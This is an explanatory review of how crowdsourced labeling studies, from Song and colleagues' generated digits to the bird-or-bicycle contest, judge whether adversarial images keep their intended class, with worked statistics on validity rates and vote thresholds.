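# How crowdsourced labeling studies validate generated and edited adversarial images

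## Why edited and generated images need human labels

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. For an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, this is usually a picture that the program puts in a different class than people would. Whether an image counts as adversarial therefore depends partly on what people see in it. To find out, researchers run crowdsourced labeling studies, in which they pay online workers to answer a question about each image and then turn the answers into a percentage. Researchers did not need these studies when they changed pictures only slightly, but once they began to warp pictures, recolour them or generate them from scratch, they needed people to say what the results showed.

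### How a small change carried the label over

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted a definition of adversarial examples that includes any input an attacker intended to cause a mistake, however large the change. They traced the field's interest in small changes to Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2013 that a slight, carefully chosen change to the pixels could make a good classifier switch its answer while the picture looked the same to a person.

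The logic of the small change is easiest to see in the notation of Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Call the classifier f, and imagine an ideal labeler, the oracle O, that returns the true class of any image, or a "garbage class" for images that nobody could label. In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any image x′ with f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Nobody can compute O, so researchers settled for something easier to check. They took a test image x that already had a label and that the classifier got right, and looked for an x′ with

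f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, here a measure of the distance between two images. Under the ℓ∞ norm, for example, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel. These conditions replace the oracle with the assumption that O(x′) = O(x) if ε is small enough. The researcher can then copy the old label onto the new image and score thousands of images without anyone looking at them.

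The assumption can fail even within the bounds that researchers have used. Tramèr and colleagues altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to change what people saw while staying within a norm bound. A group of people labeled the results, and an image counted as changed when more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, an automated procedure changed the human label of 37% of the images, and alterations made by hand changed 88%. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within that limit. It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images, because it kept giving the original label to images that people now saw as a different digit.

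These are large changes to very simple images. For photographs the bounds are usually far tighter (one standard benchmark uses 4/255 of the brightness range), and copying the original image's label to the altered one seems reasonable there. But pixel distance is a poor guide to content. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch, then added random noise of the same total size to the original. Only the noisy picture still shows a goldfinch. A better distance measure is unlikely to make copying labels reliable either. They prove that a measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to classify any image by its nearest labeled neighbour.

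### Attacks with no labeled neighbour

Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left changes most of its pixel values, so the norm of the change is large even though the picture shows the same thing. Rotations, finer warps and colour attacks have the same effect. Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 attack, for example, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image but leaves its brightness values alone. Most such edits probably preserve the class, but a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9, and a lemon recoloured green is hard to tell from a lime. The norm is large in either case, so it cannot be used to tell which edits preserve the class.

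Generated images have no original. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) gave a class to an image generator and searched its output for pictures that a classifier got wrong. The only label available for each picture is the class given to the generator, and the picture may not show that class. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to fool a particular classifier. They point out that such training can easily go wrong, because a generator meant to draw a 1 that the classifier reads as a 7 can simply draw a 7. They also criticise a rival method whose evaluation assumed that every image kept its intended class.

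The intended label is the class that the attacker claims for the image, which is the original's class for an edited image and the class given to the generator for a generated one. An image preserves its label if people still assign it that class. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no limits on the attacker and accepted that human judges would therefore have to evaluate every image.

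### Crowd workers as a substitute for the oracle

Many of these studies recruited their judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A researcher uploads the images, writes instructions and sets a price. Each worker who takes the task sees a page with a small batch of images and clicks an answer for each. The page need not show the intended label or the classifier's answer. Several workers judge each image, and a rule, often a majority vote, combines their answers into one label, which the researcher treats as O(x). Song and colleagues' study put ten images on a page and had five workers judge each image, while *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used nine images per page and three workers per image.

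Crowdsourced labels are imperfect. Workers are paid by the task, which encourages them to rush, and a vote can be wrong because someone misread the instructions or clicked at random, as well as because the image is unclear. Researchers therefore add safeguards. Dunn and colleagues, for example, admitted only workers with good track records, included images with known labels and set a minimum answering time. Workers also answer only the question they are shown, which may not be the one that the paper's claim depends on.

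### Class, realism and alteration

In studies of adversarial images, researchers have asked people which class an image belongs to, whether it looks real, and whether someone has altered it. A good answer to one of these questions is often not evidence about the other two.

Take a photograph of a green lizard that Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, reproduce in several adversarial versions. One colour attack covers it in what they call "prominent and unrealistic red coloring". Hardly anyone would take that for an untouched photograph. It is still a lizard, though, and a worker choosing between lizard, bird and fish would presumably say so. (Fazlija and colleagues asked their participants about modification and not about class, so there is no vote to cite. With a finer list of reptiles the answer might be less certain, since the colour is part of the class name "green lizard".)

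Suppose a generator is asked for a 1 but produces a realistic 7. The image fails as an attack, because a classifier that answers "7" is right. Anyone who trusted the intended label would wrongly count that answer as a successful attack. Song and colleagues show examples of this mismatch, in which workers labeled generated digits differently from the class given to the generator.

An image can also look unrealistic without having been altered. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large and widely used collection, are old, badly lit or low in resolution, and Fazlija and colleagues observe that viewers today may find them odd. They therefore ask whether altered images match the source collection, including its odd photographs, rather than an ideal of photographic quality. An image generated from scratch has no original to alter, so studies can only ask whether it looks real or whether viewers can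 pick it out from a set of real images.

The right question to ask labelers depends on what the attacker needs. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can still see the fight. Other attackers can submit any image that does not arouse suspicion, so the relevant test is whether the image looks realistic. An attacker whose change must go unnoticed even beside the original faces a much stricter test.

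### Is imperceptibility part of the definition?

The term "unrestricted adversarial example" has carried at least three definitions, which differ in how many of these questions they build in. Song and colleagues write o for the oracle and 𝒪 for the set of images it covers, and define the unrestricted adversarial examples of a classifier f as

{ x ∈ 𝒪 : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

Song and colleagues count an image as adversarial if its human label differs from the model's label, even if it isn't close to an original image. Ordinary small-change adversarial examples are a special case. The image must also belong to a set 𝒪, which they intend to contain the images that look realistic to humans. Dunn and colleagues also require the labels to differ, but they widen 𝒪 to any image with a recognisable class. A crude, obviously machine-made 4 that a model classifies as a 9 is an adversarial example under their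 definition, but arguably not under Song and colleagues'.

Fazlija and colleagues require more. They start with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model predicts correctly, and transform it without using a pixel norm to limit the change. The resulting image x′ must meet three conditions. In these conditions, P_H(y | x) is the share of human annotators who give x the label y, and R_H(x) is the human rating of how modified x looks.

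1. Semantic preservation: argmax P_H(y | x) = argmax P_H(y | x′), taken over the labels y. The most common human label stays the same.
2. Attack success: f(x′) ≠ argmax P_H(y | x′). The model disagrees with that label.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, for originals x drawn from the source collection. The average ratings of altered and original images differ by no more than a tolerance Δ, which they set at 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

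The formula for semantic preservation requires only a most common answer, not a majority, so an image that 40% of annotators call a lizard, 35% a snake and 25% a frog would pass. Fazlija and colleagues test imperceptibility on averages over an attack's whole output, so an attack can pass even if a few of its images are obviously altered, as long as many others are subtle. They leave out images generated from scratch because there is no original x to compare.

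The main disagreement is over whether changes to an image must be imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues present their conditions as a precise version of what earlier benchmark and competition papers, including Brown and colleagues', had assumed informally. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rules of Brown and colleagues' contest, which require only that human judges find an attacking image unambiguously a bird or a bicycle and that the model confidently give it the other label. An obviously doctored image of a bird could therefore qualify. Song and colleagues similarly argue that any input that fools the classifier without confusing people is a potential threat. Their example is a specially made stop sign that need not closely resemble the one it replaces.

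Condition 3 excludes images that would do real damage when an attacker only has to fool a model, but a label vote is too weak a test when the attacker also has to get past a person. It is probably more useful to keep the broad definition of an adversarial example, an image that people can classify but a model gets wrong, made without a limit on pixel change, and to treat imperceptibility as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. By that definition, the red lizard is an adversarial example if people call it a lizard and the model does not, but it is not an imperceptible one. Fazlija and colleagues are surely right that a paper cannot support a claim of imperceptibility by showing that people still recognise the object.

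### The validity rate and the choices behind it

For the question of class, the usual result is a validity rate:

validity rate = (tested images whose combined human answer matches the intended label) ÷ (all tested images that the study counts).

Song et al. and Dunn et al. call this figure their attack's success rate, because every image they tested had already fooled the classifier. Elsewhere, "attack success rate" means the share of attempts that fool the model, regardless of what people see in the image, so reported success rates may not be comparable. The figure also depends on which images the study includes, what it asks the workers, how it combines their votes, and what it drops.

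Selecting the images that a classifier appears to get wrong concentrates the generator's own mistakes. Suppose that a generator produces 1,000 images and 950 of them show the requested class. A classifier gets 10% of those 950 wrong, which is 95 images, and correctly classifies the 50 that show something else. Its answer differs from the intended label on all 145 of these images, but only 95 are classifier errors, so the validity rate is 66% even though the generator is right 95% of the time. With a better classifier, which has an error rate of 2%, only 19 of 69 selected images would be valid, or 28%. Song and colleagues argue, on assumptions that they describe as relatively strong, that such a disagreement is more likely to be the classifier's error than the generator's. Even when that is true, as in the first case, many of the selected images can be invalid. In *Defuse* (2021), a study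 that used generated digits to debug classifiers, annotators agreed with one another slightly less on images from regions where the classifier failed, which suggests that those images were more ambiguous.

The wording of the task and the answer options can also change the label. If workers have to pick a digit for a smudged stroke between a 1 and a 7, some may choose 1. Some of those workers may switch to "N/A" if it is offered, while others who wouldn't have chosen 1 may say yes if the only question is whether the image is a 1.

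The measured validity rate also depends on how workers' votes are combined. Suppose each worker independently gives the intended label with probability 0.8 on every image. Single votes then yield a validity rate of 80%. With the same images and workers, requiring a majority of five yields 94%, requiring four out of five yields 74%, and requiring all five yields 33%. Real votes are not independent, because hard images are hard for everybody, so the gaps should be narrower in practice but in the same direction. A majority vote accepts images that some workers labeled differently, while a unanimity rule can reject a good image because of one careless answer.

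Studies also discard some workers and images. Removing workers who fail a check may raise the validity rate by excluding random answers. Removing images is riskier because it can inflate the rate. If workers give 80 of 100 images the intended label, give 10 another label and mark 10 as unclassifiable, the validity rate is 80% with the unclassifiable images in the denominator and 89% without them.

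## Generated digits and faces: five votes and an N/A button

In 2018 Song and colleagues attacked classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits, SVHN house numbers, and CelebA celebrity faces, which they sorted into female and male. They chose these datasets partly because workers could easily tell the classes apart. Their generator turns a class and a list of random numbers into an image, and the attack adjusts the numbers until the classifier assigns the image to a different class. If the search fails, it starts again with new numbers. The classifier had therefore already given every image shown to workers a label other than the intended one.

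For the house numbers and faces, the search also favoured images that a second classifier, trained along with the generator, put in the intended class. Song and colleagues gave this preference zero weight for MNIST, so only the generator's training and a penalty for moving far from the numbers the search started from kept a digit in its intended class.

### The task and its N/A button

Beside each image, workers saw a button for each class and one marked "N/A". Song and colleagues took the majority answer of five workers as the true label and counted the image as a success if that label matched the intended one. Images that most workers marked N/A stayed in the total as failures, which is stricter than excluding them.

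The N/A button is a rejection option, which lets the worker decline every class. Without it, the task would have been a forced choice, and workers would have had to label even a scribble as a digit.

The instructions told workers to press N/A if the image "is not legitimate or does not belong to any class", which combines two judgments in one button. A wobbly 4 that looks machine-made but is readable belongs to a class, yet a worker could reasonably think it isn't legitimate. Some N/A votes may therefore be about realism, which would make the validity rate lower than if workers had judged class alone. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests classifiers on generated images, gave its annotators clearer instructions. They were told to ignore realism and could answer "partly class" if they recognised parts of the object but weren't sure of it. Song and colleagues' workers had no such middle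 answer, so an unsure worker could either choose a class or press N/A.

With eleven buttons, five votes can also split two, two and one. Song and colleagues do not say how they labeled such an image. If they required three matching votes, it would count as a failure whatever its intended label.

### The check on ordinary digits

To test the setup, Song and colleagues had workers label ordinary MNIST images, and the majority answer matched the known label 99.6% of the time. This rules out problems such as a confusing page or workers mostly clicking at random. It is much weaker evidence that the labels are reliable for images that people find hard to read.

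One reason is that a majority vote hides careless work when the image is clear, but not when it is ambiguous. Suppose one answer in ten is a random click on one of the ten digits and every other answer to a clear digit is correct. The majority of five would still be right 99.4% of the time, very close to the result that Song and colleagues got. Now suppose the same crowd sees a smudge that attentive workers call a 1 with probability 60% and a 7 otherwise. Five attentive workers would produce a majority for 1 about 68% of the time. With one random click in ten, that falls to 59%.

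The check also doesn't test the N/A button. Every ordinary digit has a right answer among the ten digits, so a worker who never noticed the button could have scored perfectly. A better check would include scribbles that belong to no class and ambiguous digits that a larger group had already labeled. Song and colleagues report the check only for MNIST, so it is unclear how well the page worked for faces or for SVHN, whose small colour photographs often show other digits close to the one being labeled.

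### Validity by digit

The largest test used two certified defenses for MNIST, one from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other from Kolter and Wong. A certified defense is a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for a given share of images, no pixel change up to a stated limit can alter its answer. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images for each digit and each defense, and the table gives the percentage that workers assigned to the intended digit.

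| Intended digit | Raghunathan and colleagues' defense | Kolter and Wong's defense |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| All | 86.6 | 88.8 |

Workers did not recognize about half of the intended 1s as 1s, a far worse result than for any other digit. These failures account for nearly 40% of the invalid images for each defense. Without the 1s, the overall rates would be 90.8% and 92.3%. Song and colleagues don't offer a reason. A plausible guess is that a 1 is a single stroke, so there are few ways to make a classifier mislabel it without adding ink that makes people misread it too. The overall figure therefore depends on how many images of each digit the study includes, and an attacker free to pick the digit would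 avoid 1s.

Song and colleagues compare the 88.8% with Kolter and Wong's guarantee that pixel changes of up to 0.1 can succeed on at most 5.8% of test images. The 5.8% is a share of all test images, whereas the 88.8% is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier, after as many attempts as the search needed, so it is not the success rate of a single attempt. The comparison does show that a guarantee about small changes to existing images gives no protection against new ones, though Song and colleagues say they have not broken the guarantee itself.

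They also attacked classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. This time each attack aimed for a particular wrong answer, with 100 images for each combination of intended and target class. Workers confirmed the intended label for 85.2% of the MNIST images, 84.2% of the house numbers and 91.1% of the faces. When a second version of the attack added a little pixel noise to the generated images, the rates were 85.0%, 91.6% and 86.7%. With 9,000 images, the improvement on house numbers is too large to be chance. The noise may help fool the classifier, so that the search doesn't have to alter the digit as much. The drop on faces may be chance, since two classes give only two combinations, or about 200 faces.

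The faces also had the highest rate of the first three, but the task was easier to pass. A worker guessing between female and male would match the intended label half the time, compared with one time in ten for digits.

According to an appendix, all five workers chose the same label for more than 40% to 50% of these images, depending on the collection, and for about 55% of the faces. If Song and colleagues had required all five to agree, at most about 55% of the faces could have passed, and fewer if some of the unanimous labels were not the intended ones. They give no comparable figure for ordinary digits or faces, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from the images and how much from the workers.

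### Telling generated digits from real ones

A simpler way to beat a certified defense is to change the pixels by more than its guarantee covers. Song and colleagues argued that the result would look obviously altered, and tested this with a standard attack that changes the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most misleads the classifier. They raised the limit on each pixel's change to 0.31 for one defense and 0.2 for the other, which gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%, close to those of their own attack. Workers then saw an adversarial image beside a randomly chosen MNIST digit and had to say which was synthetic. Workers who could see no difference would be right half the time.

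In attacks on Raghunathan and colleagues' defense, workers picked out 92.9% of the heavily perturbed images and 76.8% of the generated ones. For Kolter and Wong's defense, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. The generated digits were harder to pick out in both cases, but workers still did so much more often than chance. If workers could tell the difference in some pairs and guessed in the rest, a score of 76.8% means that they could tell in about 54% of pairs, and a score of 92.9% means that they could tell in about 86%.

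The two success rates in this comparison measure different things. Song and colleagues report no human labels for the perturbed images, and the 86.0% is the share of those images that the classifier failed to assign the original digit's label. The 86.6% is the share of classifier failures in which people confirmed the intended label. If workers had labeled the perturbed digits too, they might have rejected some, and the true success rate would have been lower than 86.0%. It probably wouldn't have been much lower, because this attack changes pixels to mislead a classifier and doesn't try to change the digit that people see. (The altered digits that changed human labels in Tramèr and colleagues' work came from methods built for that purpose, with a limit of 0.4.) Still, copying the original label without checking it is risky when an image has been altered enough for nine in ten workers to notice.

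### Retraining the generator to fool a classifier

Song and colleagues searched the output of a finished generator, whereas Dunn, Melham and Kroening (2019), in *Generating Realistic Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs using Dual-Objective GAN Training*, kept training the generator, rewarding it both for realistic images and for images that Kolter and Wong's classifier got wrong. They later expanded the work with Hadrien Pouget into *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. They collected 100 human judgments for each pair of intended and target labels. In attacks where any wrong answer counted as a success, 80% of the images kept their intended label.

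Dunn and colleagues call this roughly comparable to Song and colleagues' 88.8% against the same classifier. With 100 judgments in a cell, a true rate of 80% could easily appear as 72% or 88%, so differences between individual digits are not very reliable. If the judgments are single answers rather than majority votes, that alone could explain the gap between the two studies.

Dunn and colleagues did more than Song and colleagues to guard against careless work. Their instructions asked workers to give particular answers to certain questions to show that they had read the instructions, and about 10% of the work failed this test. The images with known labels led to almost no rejections. This fits the earlier worry about clean images, since someone who skips the instructions can still recognise a clear 7, but the instruction test may also have already removed the careless workers. Dunn and colleagues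 also discarded all the data from anyone who left more than 1% of the questions unanswered.

Dunn and colleagues tested realism by hiding one generated digit among nine real ones and asking workers to find it. A bonus for each correct answer nearly doubled the pay for that image. Workers failed to find the generated digit about half the time, whereas they would have failed nine times in ten if the images were perfectly realistic. In a second test, which used pairs as Song and colleagues had, workers mistook the generated digit for the real one in 24% of pairs, compared with 21.8% for Song and colleagues' images. That two-point difference is weak evidence of greater realism, because Dunn and colleagues paid a bonus and Song and colleagues reported none.

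The study's most informative experiment is an ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributes. Dunn and colleagues took the ordinary generator, before any training against the classifier, and collected the images for which the classifier's answer differed from the intended label. Only 66% of these were valid, and 58% when the wrong answer had to be a particular digit.

These images were no less realistic than the retrained generator's, since workers failed to pick them out from among nine real digits slightly more often (53% of the time). A realism test would therefore have missed the difference in validity. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports a similar result for diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. As the researchers added more wrongly labeled pictures to the training data, the generated images matched the requested class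 less often, while a standard score of image quality stayed about the same. A classifier, not people, judged the class in that experiment, but a generator trained on wrong labels can evidently still produce good images.

### What selecting by misclassification does

A rate of 66% seems low for a generator of handwritten digits, and it doesn't mean that the generator drew the wrong digit a third of the time. The earlier example of 1,000 images showed how selecting a classifier's apparent errors concentrates the generator's mistakes, and a formula covers the general case. Let g be the share of generated images that don't show the requested class. Let e be the classifier's error rate on the images that do show it, and let d be the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the intended label on the images that don't. Then

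validity rate = (1 − g)e ÷ [(1 − g)e + gd].

If g is 2%, e is 1% and d is 95%, a set of 10,000 images contains 9,800 good images and 200 bad ones. The classifier gets 98 of the good images wrong and disagrees with the intended label on 190 of the bad ones. Only 98 of the 288 apparent successes are real, a validity rate of 34%.

The formula can also be solved for how often the generator draws the wrong digit. Song and colleagues measured the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's classifier on ordinary MNIST test digits at 98.2%, so e is about 1.8% if generated digits are no harder for it than real ones. With d at 95% again, even a generator that drew the wrong digit in only about 1% of cases would be enough to produce the 66% that Dunn and colleagues found.

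An attack searches for good images that the classifier gets wrong, which raises e. If e in the example rises from 1% to 10% and nothing else changes, the validity rate rises from 34% to 84%. But the attack can also raise g, because one way to get an intended 1 classified as a 7 is to draw a real 7. The rise from 66% to 80% in Dunn and colleagues' study suggests that retraining increased real classifier errors by more than it increased wrong digits, though it may have increased both. For instance, if the classifier disagreed with the intended label on half of the retrained generator's output, a validity rate of 80% would mean that at least 10% of that output no longer showed the intended digit, compared with an estimated 1% for the ordinary generator.

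### An argument that the classifier is usually at fault

Song and colleagues' argument that such disagreements are more often the classifier's error stands in an appendix. They begin with a linear function that turns m inputs into n outputs by means of a table of numbers W, whose entries are random, independent and no larger than K in size. If no input changes by more than ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change in the outputs satisfies

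(1/n) max ‖WΔx‖₁ ≤ 4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm.

The bound shrinks when there are fewer inputs or more outputs. A generator turns a few random numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores (784 into ten for MNIST). Song and colleagues conclude that a small change to the random numbers should disturb the generator less than the resulting change in the image disturbs the classifier. They acknowledge that they have not proved this for real networks, which are not linear.

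The bound supports this conclusion less than it seems to. No entry of W exceeds K and no input moves by more than ε, so no output can move by more than εKm. This holds for every such table, random or not, and εKm is already the last term of the formula. The square-root term, the only place where the number of outputs appears, just makes the bound looser. The bound therefore shows only that outputs have a lower limit on how far they can move when a function has fewer inputs, and a classifier's outputs may move far less than its limit allows. The certified defenses in particular were trained not to react to small pixel changes, so they are unlikely to behave like random tables.

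Adding a short bar across the top of a 1 changes few pixels but can turn it into a 7, so a generator can satisfy the stability bound and still produce the wrong digit. The argument also covers only searches that start from a good image, while the main source of invalid images in the ablation is starting images that were already wrong.

Song and colleagues claim that the attack makes e large compared with g in the formula for the validity rate. Their workers' votes support this for most digits, with more than 80% of the images valid. For the digit 1 against Raghunathan and colleagues' defense, only 48.3% were valid, so a disagreement was slightly more likely to mean that the generator had failed to produce a recognisable 1 than that the classifier had made a mistake. The evidence for blaming the classifier comes from the votes, and nobody could have predicted from the bound which digits would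 be exceptions.

### Checking the starting image first

One remedy is to have people look at the image both before and after the attack. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* with BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet-style photographs. They skipped any generated image that the classifier did not assign to the intended class. For each remaining image, five judges voted on whether it showed that class. The altered version went to a vote only if a majority said yes.

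In a typical run, the judges voted on about 192 starting images and rejected about 53 of them, or 28%. The classifier had agreed with the intended class on every one of these, so agreement between generator and classifier was a poor guide to what people saw. Screening keeps these failures out of the final rate, which then measures only the attack's effect on images that passed. However, only the judges who had voted to keep a starting image judged its altered version. They were the more lenient judges for that image and had just said yes to the same class, and both factors would tend to raise the rate.

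A rate obtained this way no longer describes unscreened output. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) reused the method to find faults in classifiers and assumed that each starting image showed its intended class. The researchers cite their earlier human tests as showing that about 80% of altered images keep the label of the starting image, and add that the generator consistently produces images of the desired class. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a rejection rate of 28%. If 72% of starting images show the intended class and 80% of those keep their label, only about 58% of the altered images would show the intended class.

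They consider 80% high enough to reveal faults, and even 58% might be enough for that purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier can mistake a castle for a palace needs only a few clear cases and can discard the rest by eye. But someone who wants to know how often the mistake happens, or which of two classifiers is more robust, can't ignore the invalid images, because the more accurate classifier will tend to have a larger share of them.

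In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) started their search only from images that the classifier read as intended, which for simple digits should remove most of the generator's own mistakes. The search then altered the generator's random numbers, in larger and larger steps if it made no progress, until the classifier changed its answer. These alterations could still change the image's true class. The study also used Mechanical Turk, where two workers judged each image by choosing one of ten digit buttons or "Not a handwritten digit", the format that Riccio and Tonella had used in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022).

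With the same general type of generator that Song and colleagues used, and the larger of two initial step sizes, the search produced 96 misclassified MNIST images. Workers recognised some digit in 67 of them, but the intended digit in only 42. Maryam and colleagues report this as 63% because they divide 42 by the 67 recognisable images. Song and colleagues would have divided by all 96, which gives 44%, about half their own rate. Part of the difference comes from the voting rule, because an image could not count as valid if the two workers disagreed about whether it showed a digit at all. But most of the 25 recognisable images that failed must have changed from one digit to another during the search.

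The results were worse for house numbers. Workers recognised a digit in 30 of the 83 misclassified images and the intended digit in 15, a validity rate of 18%, compared with 84.2% for Song and colleagues. It probably matters a great deal that Song and colleagues' search for house numbers favoured images that a second classifier still put in the intended class, while Maryam and colleagues' search used only the classifier under attack.

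## Bird or bicycle: requiring every judge to agree

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in 2018 with a much stricter rule than Song and colleagues' five-vote majority. An image would count against a classifier only if every judge agreed on what it showed. Judges could also answer that an image was unclear, and one such answer would exclude it.

### The rules of the contest

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would submit classifiers that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have full access to each classifier's code and could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, such as a new photograph, a composite, a 3D rendering or the output of an image generator. A classifier could abstain on any number of attacking images, but it would lose if it gave a confident wrong answer on even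 one. It also had to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs and get those right.

The organisers planned to pick the most promising defenses and offer a small prize to whoever broke them. Half of the prize money would go to the first defense that survived 90 days of these attacks. At the end of each week, the organisers would publish all the attacking images they had received, then send them to the judges. Defenders who thought an accepted image was ambiguous could appeal to a review board, which could ask more people or decide for itself. Each judge's answers would also be public, listed under an ID, so anyone could check whether a decision was reasonable.

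### What the judges would answer

In the main text of the proposal, the judge's task is a single question with three answers: bird, bicycle, or "ambiguous / not obvious". The full instructions, in an appendix, split the task into two questions. Each judge first says whether a bird, or a depiction of one, appears anywhere in the photo, and then answers the same question about a bicycle. Both questions have four answers, from "definitely yes" through two unsure answers to "definitely no". A judge can choose "definitely yes" only if also confident that no other judge would guess "no", so someone who is sure that a blurred shape is a bird, but expects others to doubt it, should choose an unsure answer.

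Judges who ruled out one class but not the other would then outline the largest bird or bicycle. They would say whether it was entirely inside the frame, unobstructed, and real, not a painting, toy or sculpture (photorealistic renderings were acceptable). At least three judges would see each image. It would pass only if all of them answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, and the object took up at least half of the picture and met those three conditions.

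Many ordinary photographs would fail. A sparrow on a distant branch is too small, a bicycle behind a lamp post is partly hidden, and a bicycle with a bird painted on its frame contains both classes. Suitable images can also fail, because all three judges must pass them on all six conditions. If each judgment were independently correct 98% of the time, a suitable image would pass only about 70% of the time.

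Brown and Olsson say they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, so that if classifiers still made confident mistakes on large, complete, unmistakable birds, nobody could blame the pictures.

### "Ambiguous" as a valid answer

With only two classes, judges need an option to reject an image. If three judges had to label a picture of random noise as either a bird or a bicycle, and guessed, they would all agree a quarter of the time, and the noise would then have a unanimous label. A picture of a bird riding a bicycle, Brown and Olsson's example of an ambiguous image, could be worse. All the judges might choose the bird because it is more striking, and their agreement would hide that "bicycle" is also a fair answer.

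Song and colleagues' N/A button left it unclear whether a worker was rejecting an image's class or its realism. Under the appendix instructions, the organisers of this contest could work out from the judges' answers about each object whether an image was ambiguous and why, so the judges would not have needed an "ambiguous" button. "Definitely yes" for both objects means that the image contains both, "definitely no" for both means that it contains neither, and an unsure answer means that it is hard to read. The image fails in all three cases.

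The option also limits what the contest could measure. Judges and classifier each have three possible outcomes, and only two of the nine combinations break a defense. Either the judges unanimously see a bird and the classifier answers "bicycle", or the reverse. A classifier that is certain that random noise is a bird is not penalized. This is fair because noise has no true label, but a classifier could win the contest and still be dangerously overconfident about unclear images. Brown and colleagues motivate the contest with a self-driving car that is confident there is nobody in front of it. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked van is an obvious worry, but a picture of a bird hidden to the same degree would fail the test for hidden parts.

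With better classifiers, the judges would probably have seen more unclear images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a classifier trained on the bird-or-bicycle photographs to resist attacks. When the researchers altered pictures of bicycles to mislead it, the results had obvious features of birds, and vice versa. They did not ask people to label these pictures, but a judge who sees something birdlike in a bicycle can't easily answer that there is definitely no bird.

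### Why a contest needs a stricter rule than a paper

One wrongly accepted image could cost a defender in the contest half of the prize money, whereas in a study of 10,000 images it would change the validity rate by 0.01 percentage points.

Each attacking team could submit ten images a day, or 900 in 90 days. Suppose a team submits 900 unclear pictures, the classifier confidently calls all of them bicycles, and the judges wrongly accept an average of one in a thousand as an unmistakable bird. The chance that at least one picture gets through is 59%. If the judges make this mistake only once in 10,000 pictures, the chance is still about 9%.

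Wrongly rejecting an image does less harm than wrongly accepting one. The attacker can submit a similar image the next day, which Brown and colleagues expected to be easier than an appeal in most cases. They also planned to have the review board look again at every rejected image before any defense won the main prize. These remedies make it reasonable to choose a rule that errs towards rejection.

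Resubmission weakens the rule, however. If each judge has a 30% chance of accepting a picture, three independent judges would all accept it 2.7% of the time. An attacker who sends ten slight variations a day, each seen by new judges, has a 24% chance of getting at least one accepted on the first day and an 85% chance by the end of a week. A defender could then appeal by pointing out that judges had rejected dozens of nearly identical pictures, so the right of appeal probably matters as much as the threshold.

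### How the threshold changes the result

The effect of an agreement threshold is easy to calculate if each of n judges independently names the intended label with probability p. The chances of acceptance are

majority: the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2

unanimity: pⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. The table gives the results as percentages.

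| p | Majority of 3 | All 3 | Majority of 5 | All 5 | Majority of 9 | All 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.6 | 2.7 | 16.3 | 0.2 | 9.9 | under 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 3.1 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 78.4 | 34.3 | 83.7 | 16.8 | 90.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 97.2 | 72.9 | 99.1 | 59.0 | 99.9 | 38.7 |
| 0.99 | over 99.9 | 97.0 | over 99.9 | 95.1 | over 99.9 | 91.4 |

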